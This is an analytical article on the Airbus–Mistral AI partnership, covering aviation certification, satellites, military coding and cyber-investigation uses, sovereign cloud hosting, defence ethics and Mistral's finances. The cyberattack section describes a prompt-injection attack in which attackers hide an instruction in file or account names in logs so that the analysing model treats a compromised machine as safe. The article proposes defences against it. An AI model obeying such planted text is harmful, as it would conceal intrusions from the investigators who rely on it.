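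Airbus could also limit the conditions of use, for instance to daylight, good visibility and a list of airports where it has tested the system. Ordinary software would switch the function off outside those conditions. This leaves fewer situations to test but removes some of the benefit, because a pilot can already see the runway in clear daylight at a familiar airport. The system would then mainly be useful as an independent check, or if the pilots were incapacitated.

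Human approval works best when there is time for it. A crew choosing a diversion airport in cruise may have several minutes to check the model's suggestion against the weather reports. On a normal approach, an airliner descends the last 60 metres in about 16 seconds. A pilot can't examine the model's reasoning in that time and has to check its answer against something independent, such as the view of the runway. For a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that operators may trust a system too much or too little.

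An assistant for taxiing could combine all four methods. The companies have published no design, but a sensible one might work like this at an airport whose map is in the system:

1. Speech recognition turns the controller's radio message into text.
2. A small language model converts the text into a fixed form, with the taxiways in order and the point where the aircraft must stop.
3. Conventional software compares the route with the airport map. It rejects taxiways that don't connect, and treats every runway as forbidden unless the message explicitly allows the aircraft to cross it.
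4. The pilot sees the route beside the original message and accepts or rejects it. The assistant can't steer the aircraft.

The third step catches the error if the model drops the words "hold short of the runway", but not if it confuses taxiways B and D and both lead to the right place. The pilot has to notice that mistake. Pilots already repeat a controller's instructions over the radio, so the software could transcribe that reply too and warn the crew if it differs from the route on the screen. Otherwise, a pilot might repeat the instruction correctly and then follow the wrong line on the map.

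### The aviation rules so far

EASA distinguishes four levels of AI by the role people keep. Level 0 software gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act by themselves under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time. An assistant for helicopter pilots would probably belong to Level 1, and an automatic landing that the crew supervises to Level 2. A system that lands the aircraft after both pilots have collapsed looks more like Level 3.

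EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They are general specifications for trustworthy AI, on topics including the quality of training data, testing, explanations for users and the role of people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is to apply the general specifications to individual fields such as aircraft design.

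EASA's first draft rules for AI in aviation cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' reprint of the agency's announcement. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as pictures in which people have marked the runway. Unsupervised learning finds patterns without such answers. EASA has left generative AI for later. The draft therefore covers the object recogniser in Airbus's announcement, but not the language models for which Mistral is best known.

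EASA is also preparing for more automation. In June 2026 it released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which adds Level 3, symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules), and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August. Concept papers are guidance and have less force than rules, but EASA says it already applies the first two through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product when existing rules don't cover a new feature. Airbus could therefore apply for approval of an on-board model before the general rules are complete, but it would have to negotiate more of the requirements itself and might have to redo some work when the rules arrive.

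The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, affects civil aircraft indirectly through Article 108, which amended the EU's basic aviation law. When the European Commission makes aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight. EASA's proposal is meant to turn these requirements into detailed specifications for aviation, according to its consultation page. Airbus should therefore be able to deal with its usual aviation authority instead of getting a separate AI approval for the same cockpit system. The EU has since simplified parts of its AI legislation, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). If the changes affect the requirements for high-risk systems, EASA may have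 to adjust its drafts.

Rules usually state what a manufacturer must achieve, and an industry standard sets out an accepted way to achieve it. For machine learning on aircraft, that standard is ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States. In 2019, EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and its American counterpart SAE International formed a joint committee to develop it. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

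That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the final standard in June 2026. EUROCAE lists the supporting information for ED-324, and a study of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, as drafts due in mid-2027. If Mistral's contract with Airbus began in May 2026, it will then have about four years left. That is enough time for a demonstration and perhaps a modest assistant, but very little for developing a function on which an airliner's safety depends and getting it certified.

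EASA's approach also helps explain why Airbus can use Mistral's models sooner on the ground. The agency says an AI tool may not need its own approval if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. An engineer can do this by confirming a part with the full solver, and a writer can do it by checking every value in a manual. There is far less opportunity to verify the output of software that has to act during a landing.

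### What Airbus and Dassault have flown

Airbus launched its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) on 1 June 2018. Airbus wanted to show that an aircraft could find its way around an airport by image recognition, without the radio signals that guide today's automatic landings. In December 2019 an A350-1000 test aircraft took off automatically at Toulouse using its cameras. When the project ended in June 2020, Airbus reported more than 500 flights. About 450 were for collecting video to develop the software, and only six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each.

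This was a successful demonstration, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Even 30 landings without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about one landing in ten. The 450 data flights may be the more useful figure for anyone planning a similar project, because collecting pictures took far more flying than testing the result.

The DragonFly project followed in November 2020 and dealt with more difficult conditions, such as bad weather, late runway changes and airfields without equipment. In January 2023, Airbus (2023) announced that its subsidiary UpNext had begun ground and flight tests with an A350-1000. The functions tested included automatic landing, help with taxiing and automatic diversion in an emergency, for example if the crew could no longer fly. Airbus said the aim was to judge whether such systems were feasible and worth pursuing.

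Valentin, who is in charge of Airbus's AI strategy, said in June 2026 that the first phase of DragonFly had ended some years earlier and that several other projects had grown out of it. He gave no success rates. He concluded that Airbus has to try AI in real conditions to find out whether it captures good data and whether the system works. He also said that automating aircraft "remains research", and long-term research, although the demonstrations give the impression that it is further along.

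Optimate, the current project, focuses on taxiing and on complete gate-to-gate flights. UpNext first installed the equipment in an electric truck with an A350 cockpit. FlightGlobal reported that the truck had completed more than 150 hours of tests, had its own call sign at Toulouse airport and had taxied automatically after a simulated departure from a gate. UpNext also tested it at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport. A truck is a sensible choice because it meets real traffic and controllers but, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop at any moment.

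AviTrader's *Aeva® 4D LiDAR chosen by Airbus UpNext for Optimate project* (2025) reports that Aeva's sensors, which use laser light to measure the distance to objects, were on both the truck and an A350-1000 during taxiing. But Aerospace America reported, in the year before the project was due to end, that UpNext hadn't decided whether to move the automatic taxiing and anti-collision software to the A350.

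By June 2026 Airbus was more definite and said that Optimate would finish with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft. It called this the last research step before deciding whether to develop a product. That month its engineers were still testing radar, laser sensors, cameras and AI to detect obstacles, according to Euronews' *Airbus at Vivatech* (2026).

Dassault Aviation, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, has moved faster in at least one respect. In September 2026 it announced that it had tested two new AI algorithms in flight on a Rafale (Dassault Aviation, 2026). Its own engineers developed one of them. The other came from joint work with the French electronics company Thales and its AI unit, cortAIx, according to *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale* (Guillot, 2026). Dassault had turned to cortAIx only at the end of 2025, so that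 algorithm may have gone from agreement to flight in under a year.

Dassault said both were mature enough for the next versions of the Rafale, but it did not disclose what they do, so it is impossible to judge how hard the task was or how much harm an error could cause. The Rafale is also a military aircraft, so Dassault doesn't need EASA's approval for it. The tests show that a French manufacturer can get sovereign AI into a cockpit without Mistral, but they are weak evidence that Airbus could do the same in an airliner, where passengers have not agreed to the risks of an experimental system.

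### Models in orbit

A satellite's computer has to withstand radiation as well as run on limited power. Charged particles from the Sun and deep space pass through its chips, and a single particle can turn a stored 0 into a 1. If that digit is part of a model's parameter, the change is often too small to matter, but a change to certain digits can make the parameter enormous and ruin every later result without stopping the program.

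Engineers can use memory that corrects such errors, reload the parameters regularly from a protected copy, or have three computers do the same calculation and accept the majority result. All of these use extra memory, time or power. Chips built to withstand radiation are generally much slower than the latest commercial ones. Cooling is also harder because there is no air to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it into space.

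The main reason to accept these difficulties is that a satellite can often take more pictures than it can send down. Suppose it takes 1,000 pictures between two contacts with the ground, and cloud hides the land in 600 of them. A model that discards the cloudy ones on board cuts the data to send by 60%. If it wrongly labels 3% of the clear pictures as cloudy, the satellite also deletes 12 good ones, possibly including the only view of a flood. Sending a tiny version of each discarded picture would let people on the ground notice such mistakes. The European Space Agency tried this kind of filtering on Φ-sat-1, a small satellite launched in 2020.

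The partners may therefore find it easier to start with a satellite than an airliner. Nobody is on board, so the one-in-a-billion requirement doesn't apply, and a model that only sorts pictures can't put the spacecraft in danger. The owner can decide how many lost pictures are acceptable. A model that steered the satellite away from debris would need much stronger evidence that it was reliable.

Airbus builds satellites and included spacecraft in its announcement, but it didn't name a mission or a type of satellite. Its better-known AI work in this field concerns pictures that satellites have already taken, as in its OneAtlas service, which uses Google's computers on the ground. That experience and its large collection of pictures would help Airbus train an on-board model, but they don't solve the problems of radiation and power.

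Mistral has also approached the space industry directly. On 16 September 2026, Mensch and ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, signed a letter of intent in Paris. ESA (2026) said the letter covers Earth observation and engineering, advanced AI for space, and skills. The two organisations will look for uses that help engineers find knowledge, automate repetitive tasks and support technical decisions made by people. They will also examine how to run such systems on European infrastructure with safeguards for sensitive information.

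The letter of intent is a framework for exploring projects, and ESA announced no budget or delivery date with it. ESA also did not mention running models on spacecraft, although "advanced AI capabilities for space" is vague enough to include it. Of the two existing projects ESA cited, Orbit is an assistant for engineers and EVE is a specialised system for Earth science. Orbit resembles the document and engineering support that Airbus wants on the ground. Lessons from Orbit could reach Airbus through Mistral's products, which Airbus's competitors in the satellite business could also buy.

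## Military uses and control over sensitive data

In May, Airbus named two military uses, a "coding assistant" and help with "cyber investigation", both on its own highly secure computers. These uses are much closer to daily work than anything on board an aircraft, and Airbus can start without waiting for new aviation rules because neither tool has to run in flight. The difficulty is running a large model on a network with no outside connection. Other sensitive work can run on a trusted cloud, and in July 2026 Airbus signed a multi-year contract for one, covering industrial and defence applications.

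### A coding assistant for military software

Suppose a programmer has to make a military transport's mission computer work with a new radio. The assistant searches the project for the files that handle radio messages and gives them to the model along with the programmer's request. The model proposes changes to the code. If the tool is an agent, it also compiles the program, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again. The programmer and a colleague review the result.

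Mistral may be building something more specialised than its standard product. The web address of JDN's interview with Fabrice Valentin appears to contain an earlier headline saying that Mistral will develop a coding agent for military applications within Airbus's defence subsidiary. The May release mentions only an assistant.

Military source code can show how a radio resists jamming or what an aircraft does when a sensor fails. A coding assistant sends pieces of this code to the model with almost every request, so an outside server could receive much of a project within a few months. Programmers' questions can also be sensitive, since asking why a missile warning arrives late reveals the delay.

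A closed network makes the coding assistant less useful. The assistant can't look up documentation or download software libraries, so Airbus has to copy both onto the network and keep them current. When the model makes a mistake, Mistral's engineers may not be allowed to see the code involved, in which case someone at Airbus has to reproduce the problem with code that isn't sensitive. The model's training data probably included little similar code, because military code is secret and older aircraft often use programming languages that are rare in public code.

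Airbus will get the most from the assistant on projects that already have thorough automatic tests. If an old radio gave altitude in metres and its replacement gives it in feet, the model may write code that compiles but mixes up the units. If no test checks the units, a reviewer has to catch the error by reading the code, as with a drafted maintenance manual.

### Investigating a cyberattack

After a break-in, an investigator has to work out how the attackers got in, which machines they reached and what they took. The evidence is millions of log entries from different machines, in different formats. A language model can turn a question such as "which accounts used this server for the first time last week?" into a search. It can also explain what a suspicious program does and draft a timeline of the attack. Every line of that timeline should cite a log entry so the investigator can check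 it.

The logs used to investigate a cyberattack reveal the network's weaknesses, because they list its machines and accounts and show which software is out of date. Sending them to an outside service would create a second copy of the information the attackers were looking for. The investigator may also have to disconnect the network from the internet to stop the attack, which would disable a cloud tool when it was needed.

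Part of the work is sorting through automatic alerts before anyone knows there has been a break-in. Suppose a network produces 2,000 alerts a day, of which two are real, and a model keeps 95% of the real ones and discards 95% of the false ones. Analysts then have about 102 alerts to check, which takes 17 hours at ten minutes each, instead of 333 hours for all 2,000. But only about one in fifty of the remaining alerts is real, so the analysts may stop taking them seriously. The model also discards a real alert about once every ten days, though an attack usually sets off several alerts, so analysts are less likely to miss them all.

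Attackers can also control some of the text in the logs that the model reads. They choose the names of their files and accounts, and could hide an instruction in one of them to treat the machine as safe. A language model cannot reliably separate the text it should analyse from the instructions it should follow. Airbus should therefore let the model read logs but not change them or close a case, and should keep its conventional detection software running alongside it.

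### The move into cybersecurity products

On 17 November 2026, La Lettre reported that Airbus was extending its cooperation with Mistral to cybersecurity. Neither Airbus nor its subsidiary Stormshield seems to have issued a statement about it, so it is unclear what the extension covers.

Airbus has many products that could use a language model. Airbus' *European End-to-End Integrator* lists products including Orion Malware, which detects advanced malicious software, and a "tactical" security operations centre. The group has been buying cybersecurity companies, including Infodas in 2024 and, more recently, Ultra Cyber and Quarkslab, according to Airbus (2026). A model could explain to a customer in plain language why Orion had flagged a file. Unlike in the business described in the May release, Airbus would then be selling Mistral's technology to others as well as using it.

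The extension may involve a cybersecurity product for businesses that Mistral was already preparing. Mensch said in May that it would be available that year, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). The timing fits, and Stormshield could bring Mistral customers, but no source confirms the connection.

There was a market for such a product. AFP noted in May that major European banks had no access to the most advanced American models for finding and exploiting security holes, such as Anthropic's Mythos, so even a somewhat weaker European model may be useful to them. But attackers could use such a model too, so Airbus and Mistral would have to decide which customers may use it and for what.

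### Two French defence contracts

Both companies already had AI contracts with the French state. On 10 December 2025, Airbus (2025) announced a framework contract worth up to €50 million from the DGA, France's defence procurement agency. Airbus will add AI to the French armed forces' weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. The contract covers information systems that Airbus Defence and Space and Airbus Helicopters have supplied.

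The first use is to improve Spationav, the French maritime surveillance system, by automatically merging its data with satellite data. For example, software could alert an operator if a satellite detects a ship where Spationav has no record of one. The operator would otherwise have to compare the two sources by hand. Airbus named intelligence, cybersecurity and managing military telecommunications as possible later uses.

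Mistral's relationship with France's armed forces ministry began in March 2025, when the company signed a memorandum with AMIAD, the ministry's defence AI agency. The ministry described the memorandum's purpose as a "strategic rapprochement". A three-year framework agreement followed, which the ministry formally notified on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement gives the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

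No source links these two contracts to each other or to the May partnership, and Airbus did not mention Mistral when it announced the DGA contract. But AMIAD is involved in both contracts, overseeing Mistral's and working with Airbus and the DGA on the other. France created AMIAD in May 2024 to master AI and avoid depending on other countries for it, so the agency has a reason to favour a French model in French systems.

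Airbus is unlikely to start using Mistral's models in Spationav, because matching ships across different sensors requires specialised software, and a language model would mainly help operators ask questions about the results. The ministry's agreement may also not cover Airbus, since the users named so far are all public bodies, but Airbus's own licences from May would let it use the models.

### Choosing where a model runs

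Airbus has not published rules for deciding which data may go where. Jestin has said that the choice depends on how sensitive the data are, according to *Airbus Moves Critical IT Systems from U.S. Hyperscaler to Europe* (2026). A sensible procedure would ask four questions in order:

1. Has a government classified the data, or has a military customer forbidden outside hosting? If so, the data stay on a closed network, whatever that costs.
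2. Would it cause serious harm if a foreign authority obtained the data, or if someone cut off the service? If so, a trusted cloud is the least that Airbus should accept.
3. Is neither true? Then Airbus can use an ordinary cloud and choose by quality and price.
4. Do the data become more sensitive in combination? The delivery date of one spare part is harmless, but ten thousand such dates may show how many aircraft an air force can keep flying. The whole collection then needs a stricter setting than any single record.

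Whatever a model derives from the data needs the same protection as the data. This includes the users' questions, the answers and the index that the search software builds. It also includes the weights of any model that Airbus trains further on secret documents, because the model can sometimes repeat parts of those documents. Airbus could not train a model on classified code and then offer that model to its civil programmers.

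Closed networks still have to exchange some data with the outside, at least to receive new versions of the model. Airbus knows this problem well because it sells equipment to address it. *Airbus va sécuriser les données de l'armée française* (Boero, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company won a 25-year French military contract, called PARACOM, for gateways that secure exchanges between classified and unprotected networks.

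The costs of the three settings differ mostly in how they depend on use. The figures below are invented for illustration. A server for a closed network costs €400,000, lasts four years and needs another €100,000 a year for power, space and staff. Renting a similar server costs €30 an hour on a trusted cloud and €20 an hour on an ordinary one.

| Where the model runs | Typical data | Cost per year in office hours (2,000 hours) | Cost per year around the clock (8,760 hours) |
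|---|---|---|---|
| Closed network | Classified code, logs from military networks | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Trusted cloud | Aircraft designs, production systems | €60,000 | €262,800 |
| Ordinary cloud | Routine email, public documents | €40,000 | €175,200 |

On these assumptions, owning the server is cheaper than renting from the trusted cloud only if Airbus uses it for more than about 76% of the year. Military programmers mostly work office hours, so their server would stand idle at night. If secrecy rules prevent three military projects from sharing a network, Airbus needs three servers, at a total of €600,000 a year, and each is used even less if one could handle all the work. Agents that run long jobs overnight would help to spread the cost over more hours of use.

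The table doesn't show the consequences of classifying data incorrectly. Putting too much on closed networks wastes money and leaves employees with an older, slower assistant, which tempts them to paste their work into a public one. If too little is classified and a foreign authority copies the data, no one can get it back.

### From a doubtful tender to Scaleway

Airbus was not sure that a European trusted cloud could meet its needs. In December 2025 it said it would open a tender the following month for a contract worth more than €50 million and lasting up to ten years. Techzine's *Airbus wants to migrate critical apps to sovereign European cloud* reports that Jestin put the chance of finding a suitable solution at only 80%, partly because Airbus doubted that European providers were big enough.

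The tender covered the software Airbus uses to manage its finances, orders, factories, customer records and aircraft designs. Airbus had a practical reason to move this software to the cloud, since suppliers such as SAP now develop new features only for the cloud. But Jestin called some of the information "extremely sensitive from a national and European perspective".

Her main legal worry was the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Possible breakthrough* explained that it can force cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data are in Europe. The Deep Dive's *Airbus Seeks European Cloud Provider to Shield Sensitive Data from US Law* (2025) traced the tender to Microsoft's admission to French senators in July 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data out of reach of that law.

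Airbus announced its choice on 16 July 2026, slightly later than planned. Scaleway said that Airbus had compared several providers on technology, operations and legal safeguards. Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported that the more than 150 requirements Jestin described included protection against a kill switch and foreign laws. Jestin also called Scaleway's price competitive with those of the large American providers and said the company had promised to involve Airbus in planning its future products. Airbus had obtained similar influence over Mistral's roadmap two months earlier.

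Roughly 70 critical applications are due to move by the end of 2028, and the programme could grow to as many as 900 over five to six years. Airbus needs these 70 for what Jestin calls a "Minimum Viable Company", the systems that would keep it running in an emergency. Choosing them this way makes sense because a remote shut-off of these systems would do the most damage.

Airbus did not disclose the value of the agreement. The tender's minimum of €50 million over ten years would come to about €71,000 a year per application for 70 applications, or about €5,600 for 900. Large business applications cost far more than €5,600 a year to host, so Airbus will probably pay well over the minimum if the full programme goes ahead.

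Reports differ on where the applications run now. Techzine described them in December as on-premises, while *Airbus Moves Critical IT Systems from U.S. Hyperscaler to Europe* reports that the first 70 run on Amazon Web Services (AWS). This matters for sovereignty because moving software from AWS to Scaleway removes it from an American company's control, whereas moving it out of Airbus's own data centres means giving up some control in return for newer software. In that case, choosing a French host only limits the loss. Both accounts may be partly right, since the tender covered more applications than those 70.

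### Which dependencies remain

The sovereignty argument is strong for the most sensitive work, because when a Mistral model runs on a closed network, nobody outside that network can read the requests or switch the model off. A foreign government could at most stop the supply of new versions. Airbus's host, Scaleway, is not American-owned, but the CLOUD Act depends on jurisdiction rather than nationality, so a European provider with substantial business in the United States could be partly exposed to it.

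A closed network does not by itself require a European model. Google sells a version of its cloud for isolated networks, and anyone can install open-weight models from other developers. Mistral adds engineers who can work on site, possibly with French security clearance. Its government is also a customer of Airbus rather than a potential obstacle. These advantages are real, but less dramatic than the idea that American AI would expose Airbus's secrets.

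Mistral's models may be weaker than American ones. Großwald's *Airbus Partners With Mistral AI for Sovereign Models* (2026), a defence newsletter's commentary, argues that Airbus gave up some capability in exchange for control over access, data and supply, and calls this a defensible bet for military and confidential work. The argument is much weaker for routine documents, where a better American model would save time and a leak would do little harm. Airbus seems to agree, since it keeps Google for everyday use.

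Much of Airbus's other software will also stay American. Skywise, the data platform Airbus shares with airlines, remains on AWS, as does the company's technical support platform for customers. Airbus is keeping Microsoft and Google for office software, and Salesforce, Coupa and Workday for sales, purchasing and personnel. An order from American authorities could therefore still disrupt maintenance planning at many airlines, even if all 70 critical applications are safe at Scaleway.

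Chips are the hardest dependency to remove. Mistral trains and runs its models largely on Nvidia processors, which Scaleway also rents out. In April 2026 Airbus inaugurated two supercomputers from Bull, a European manufacturer, but Bull's machines also generally use processors designed in the United States. If the U.S. government restricted exports, the installed chips would keep working, but Airbus couldn't easily replace or add to them, and its models would fall behind within a few years.

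European clouds have smaller dependencies of the same sort. In *On ne rend pas un pays souverain en lui livrant une boîte*, Belfiore (2026) interviewed the founder of Clever Cloud, a French provider that competes with Scaleway. Clever Cloud has opened its AI platform to American models, and one of its services relies on FoundationDB, a database that Apple bought. FoundationDB is open source, so Apple can't withdraw the existing version, but Clever Cloud would still need programmers who could maintain it without Apple.

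Mistral's ownership could become a bigger problem than it is today. American investors, including Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, bought shares in earlier funding rounds. A minority shareholder can't order the company to hand over a customer's data, and has no access to models on a closed network. A foreign takeover would be more serious. Clever Cloud has a clause that gives a European public body access to its technical resources if Clever Cloud comes under non-European control. Airbus could ask Mistral and Scaleway for a similar protection, such as the right to obtain the training code and instructions needed to maintain its models. Neither supplier has said whether its contract includes such a right.

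Both partners also have a commercial interest in the argument. In May 2026 they joined ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in a group called the European Tech Creators, which campaigns for industrial policies that favour European technology. Their interest is a reason to check whether each project's data are sensitive enough to justify the cost, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Who decides how armed forces use the models

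Mensch wants Mistral to have no say in how military customers use its technology. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP on the day of the Airbus announcement. He argued that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy than a technology supplier to make such decisions, and asked who Mistral was to tell soldiers what they may do. He called those who disagree "ideologues". Defence accounts for 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, and the company has active contracts for the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

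In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic tried to stop the government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This led to a legal fight with the Pentagon, though tensions have since eased. Google DeepMind employees protested against the sale of their technology to Israeli and American forces.

Pope Leo XIV made a broader moral objection in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, criticising political and military leaders for leaving decisions about life and death to machines. Mensch's argument doesn't really answer this, because it concerns who has the right to decide, whereas the Pope objects that a person may no longer be deciding at all. A legitimate government could still delegate too much to a model, whether the model was French or American.

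The legitimacy argument has some force. Few people would want a software company to overrule an elected government during a war, and an army can't rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product if it dislikes a mission. Such a supplier would have its own kill switch, which Airbus wants to avoid.

But the developer also knows things that the soldiers don't. If Mistral had tested a vision model only in daylight, it would be right to forbid a customer to rely on it at night, for technical rather than ideological reasons. Mensch accepts part of this, saying that Mistral adds guardrails to stop a model from "taking unreasonable actions" and that the company is responsible for choosing its customers. Choosing customers already involves judging how they are likely to use the product.

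Mistral also faces technical limits on what it could enforce. When the model runs on a closed network, Mistral can't see what users ask it or shut it down. Mistral could write restrictions into the contract, but would depend on the customer to report any breach. Using a closed network protects Airbus from foreign interference, but it also removes Mistral's main means of preventing misuse and shifts that responsibility to the customer and its government.

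The two uses in Airbus's release are not among the most disputed military uses of AI. Investigating a cyberattack is defensive, and a programmer using a coding assistant still makes the decisions, though the program may end up in a weapon. But AFP reported that Mistral's smaller models could run inside drones and other weapons, and Mensch recommended the company's agents for military headquarters and for coordinating troops on the battlefield. Airbus promotes its own framework for AI agents in military decision-making, but it has not announced a weapon that uses a Mistral model.

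Exports would be the hardest test of Mensch's position. The May agreement lets Airbus deploy the models where it makes sense "for Airbus and its customers", and Airbus sells military equipment to many countries. If it sold a surveillance drone that ran a Mistral model, Mistral might have little say over which country bought it. The exporting government would still have to approve the sale, but the officials who license the drone may not know how the model behaves outside the conditions in which Mistral tested it.

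## Results so far and the risks of a five-year commitment

At the Paris Air Forum in June 2026, the moderator asked whether Airbus had measured any productivity gain from AI. Faury replied, "today, we don't know, and right now, we're spending money". When the moderator repeated the question, Faury called the potential gains "absolutely enormous", according to *Airbus and Mistral AI*. He qualified this forecast by saying that Airbus was at the very beginning and didn't know how far the technology would go.

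Mensch was more specific, expecting operational gains within one or two quarters and design gains later. Two quarters from the May announcement ended in late November, and no measured gain from the partnership appears to be public. By June the companies had already worked together for about a year, so on Mensch's timetable some operational gains should have appeared by then. Perhaps the early work consisted of small trials. Or Faury may have been counting everything Airbus had spent on generative AI, in which case one successful tool would make little visible difference to the overall return.

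Mensch said Mistral already sees gains at banks and in software development, where the work is entirely digital. Much of Airbus's work ends in a physical part or a procedure that someone has to test on an aircraft, so a bank's results are a poor guide to what Airbus can expect.

### How Airbus could measure a gain

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, Airbus wants to know how a drafting tool affects revisions of maintenance manuals. For three months, it records how long two similar teams take per revision, including corrections before approval. Team A then gets the tool, while team B continues without it.

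| Hours per revision | Team A, with the tool | Team B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| During the trial | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| Correcting errors found in the following six months | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Team A saved 2.5 hours, so Airbus could truthfully announce that the team had become 25% faster. Team B also saved 0.6 hours, perhaps because of a better parts database, so the tool accounts for only 1.9 of team A's 2.5 hours. Errors found later took team A an extra 0.3 hours, which reduces the saving to 1.6 hours. Airbus would have to ask its customers about those errors, since operators bear much of their cost, as in the earlier calculation for technical documents.

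The trial also has to be large enough to detect the effect. If the time per revision typically varies by about six hours from the average (the standard deviation), comparing 20 revisions done with the tool and 20 done without it gives a standard error of 1.9 hours, as large as the effect. With 200 revisions in each group, the standard error falls to 0.6 hours.

At 10,000 revisions a year and €80 an hour, saving 1.6 hours per revision is worth €1.28 million a year. If licences cost €400,000 a year and computing €300,000, Airbus would spend €700,000 a year before staff. One of the nine-person teams that Jestin described, at €150,000 per person, would add €1.35 million in the first year, and two people would then maintain the tool for €300,000 a year. Airbus would lose €770,000 in the first year and gain €280,000 in each later year, so it would break even during the fourth. If it stopped after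 two years, it would have lost €490,000 even though the tool worked.

Asking employees how much time AI saves them is much cheaper than measuring it, but their answers can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the American research organisation METR recruited 16 programmers who knew their projects well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

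The tools in that experiment are long out of date, so the 19% is no guide to what programmers would achieve with AI now. METR's follow-up, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), estimated that returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error still included no gain. Many programmers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment may have missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Airbus could avoid this problem by assigning revisions itself instead of letting writers choose.

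A larger experiment was closer to ordinary office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covered 7,137 employees at 66 companies, some of whom were chosen at random to receive an AI tool in their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, employees who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the amount or type of work these employees did. Airbus could easily see the same pattern. If a writer finishes a draft two hours earlier and it then waits a week for approval, the manual comes out no sooner. The €80 an hour in the example is a real saving only if Airbus has useful work for its writers to do in the time saved.

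### Mistral's finances

If a project takes four years to pay for itself, Mistral has to remain a good supplier for at least that long. Its finances have improved since it signed the contract. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double the €11.7 billion of a year before (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). Samsung Electronics led the round, and the co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, a fund of roughly €5 billion that the European Commission set up so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

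ASML invested again, according to Mistral, which did not disclose the amount. A year earlier, ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company, a stake that the September round would have diluted to about 9.5% if ASML had not taken part. The September investors together received about 14%, so Samsung bought less than that, well short of control. Manufacturers have now led two rounds in a row, which is good for Airbus because they have their own reasons to want Mistral to keep working on industrial products.

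Investors valued Mistral at about 21 times its 2026 revenue target, which in May Mensch put at €1 billion or more. Berthelot and Mackenzie noted that OpenAI had taken in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter alone, roughly five times what Mistral hoped to earn all year. Investors are paying for growth, and if it slows, Mistral will find it harder to raise its next round of funding.

Mistral needs that money mostly for computing. It planned to open a 10-megawatt data centre for running models at Les Ulis, near Paris, in the third quarter of 2026, and has borrowed to finance another at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that it had trained Mistral Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The company is aiming for 200 megawatts by 2027 and a gigawatt, a hundred times the size of that cluster, by 2030.

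The September round would pay for less than a third of the €10 billion Mensch expects to spend over the next few years, even if Mistral spent it all on data centres. A gigawatt of AI computing generally costs several times €10 billion once the chips are included, so Mistral will need large loans or partners to reach its target. For Airbus, the more likely danger is that Mistral survives but can't afford enough computing to keep up. European public money makes a sudden collapse less likely, but does little to reduce this risk.

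### How Mistral Large 4 compares

Stock's small cluster produced a respectable model that is clearly behind the leaders. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into one index. Private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so developers can't easily train their models for it. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reported that Large 4's score comes from a minor update of the same index.

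| Model | Developer | Weights public | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Since 4 November 2026 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Yes | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Since 29 October 2026 | 26 |

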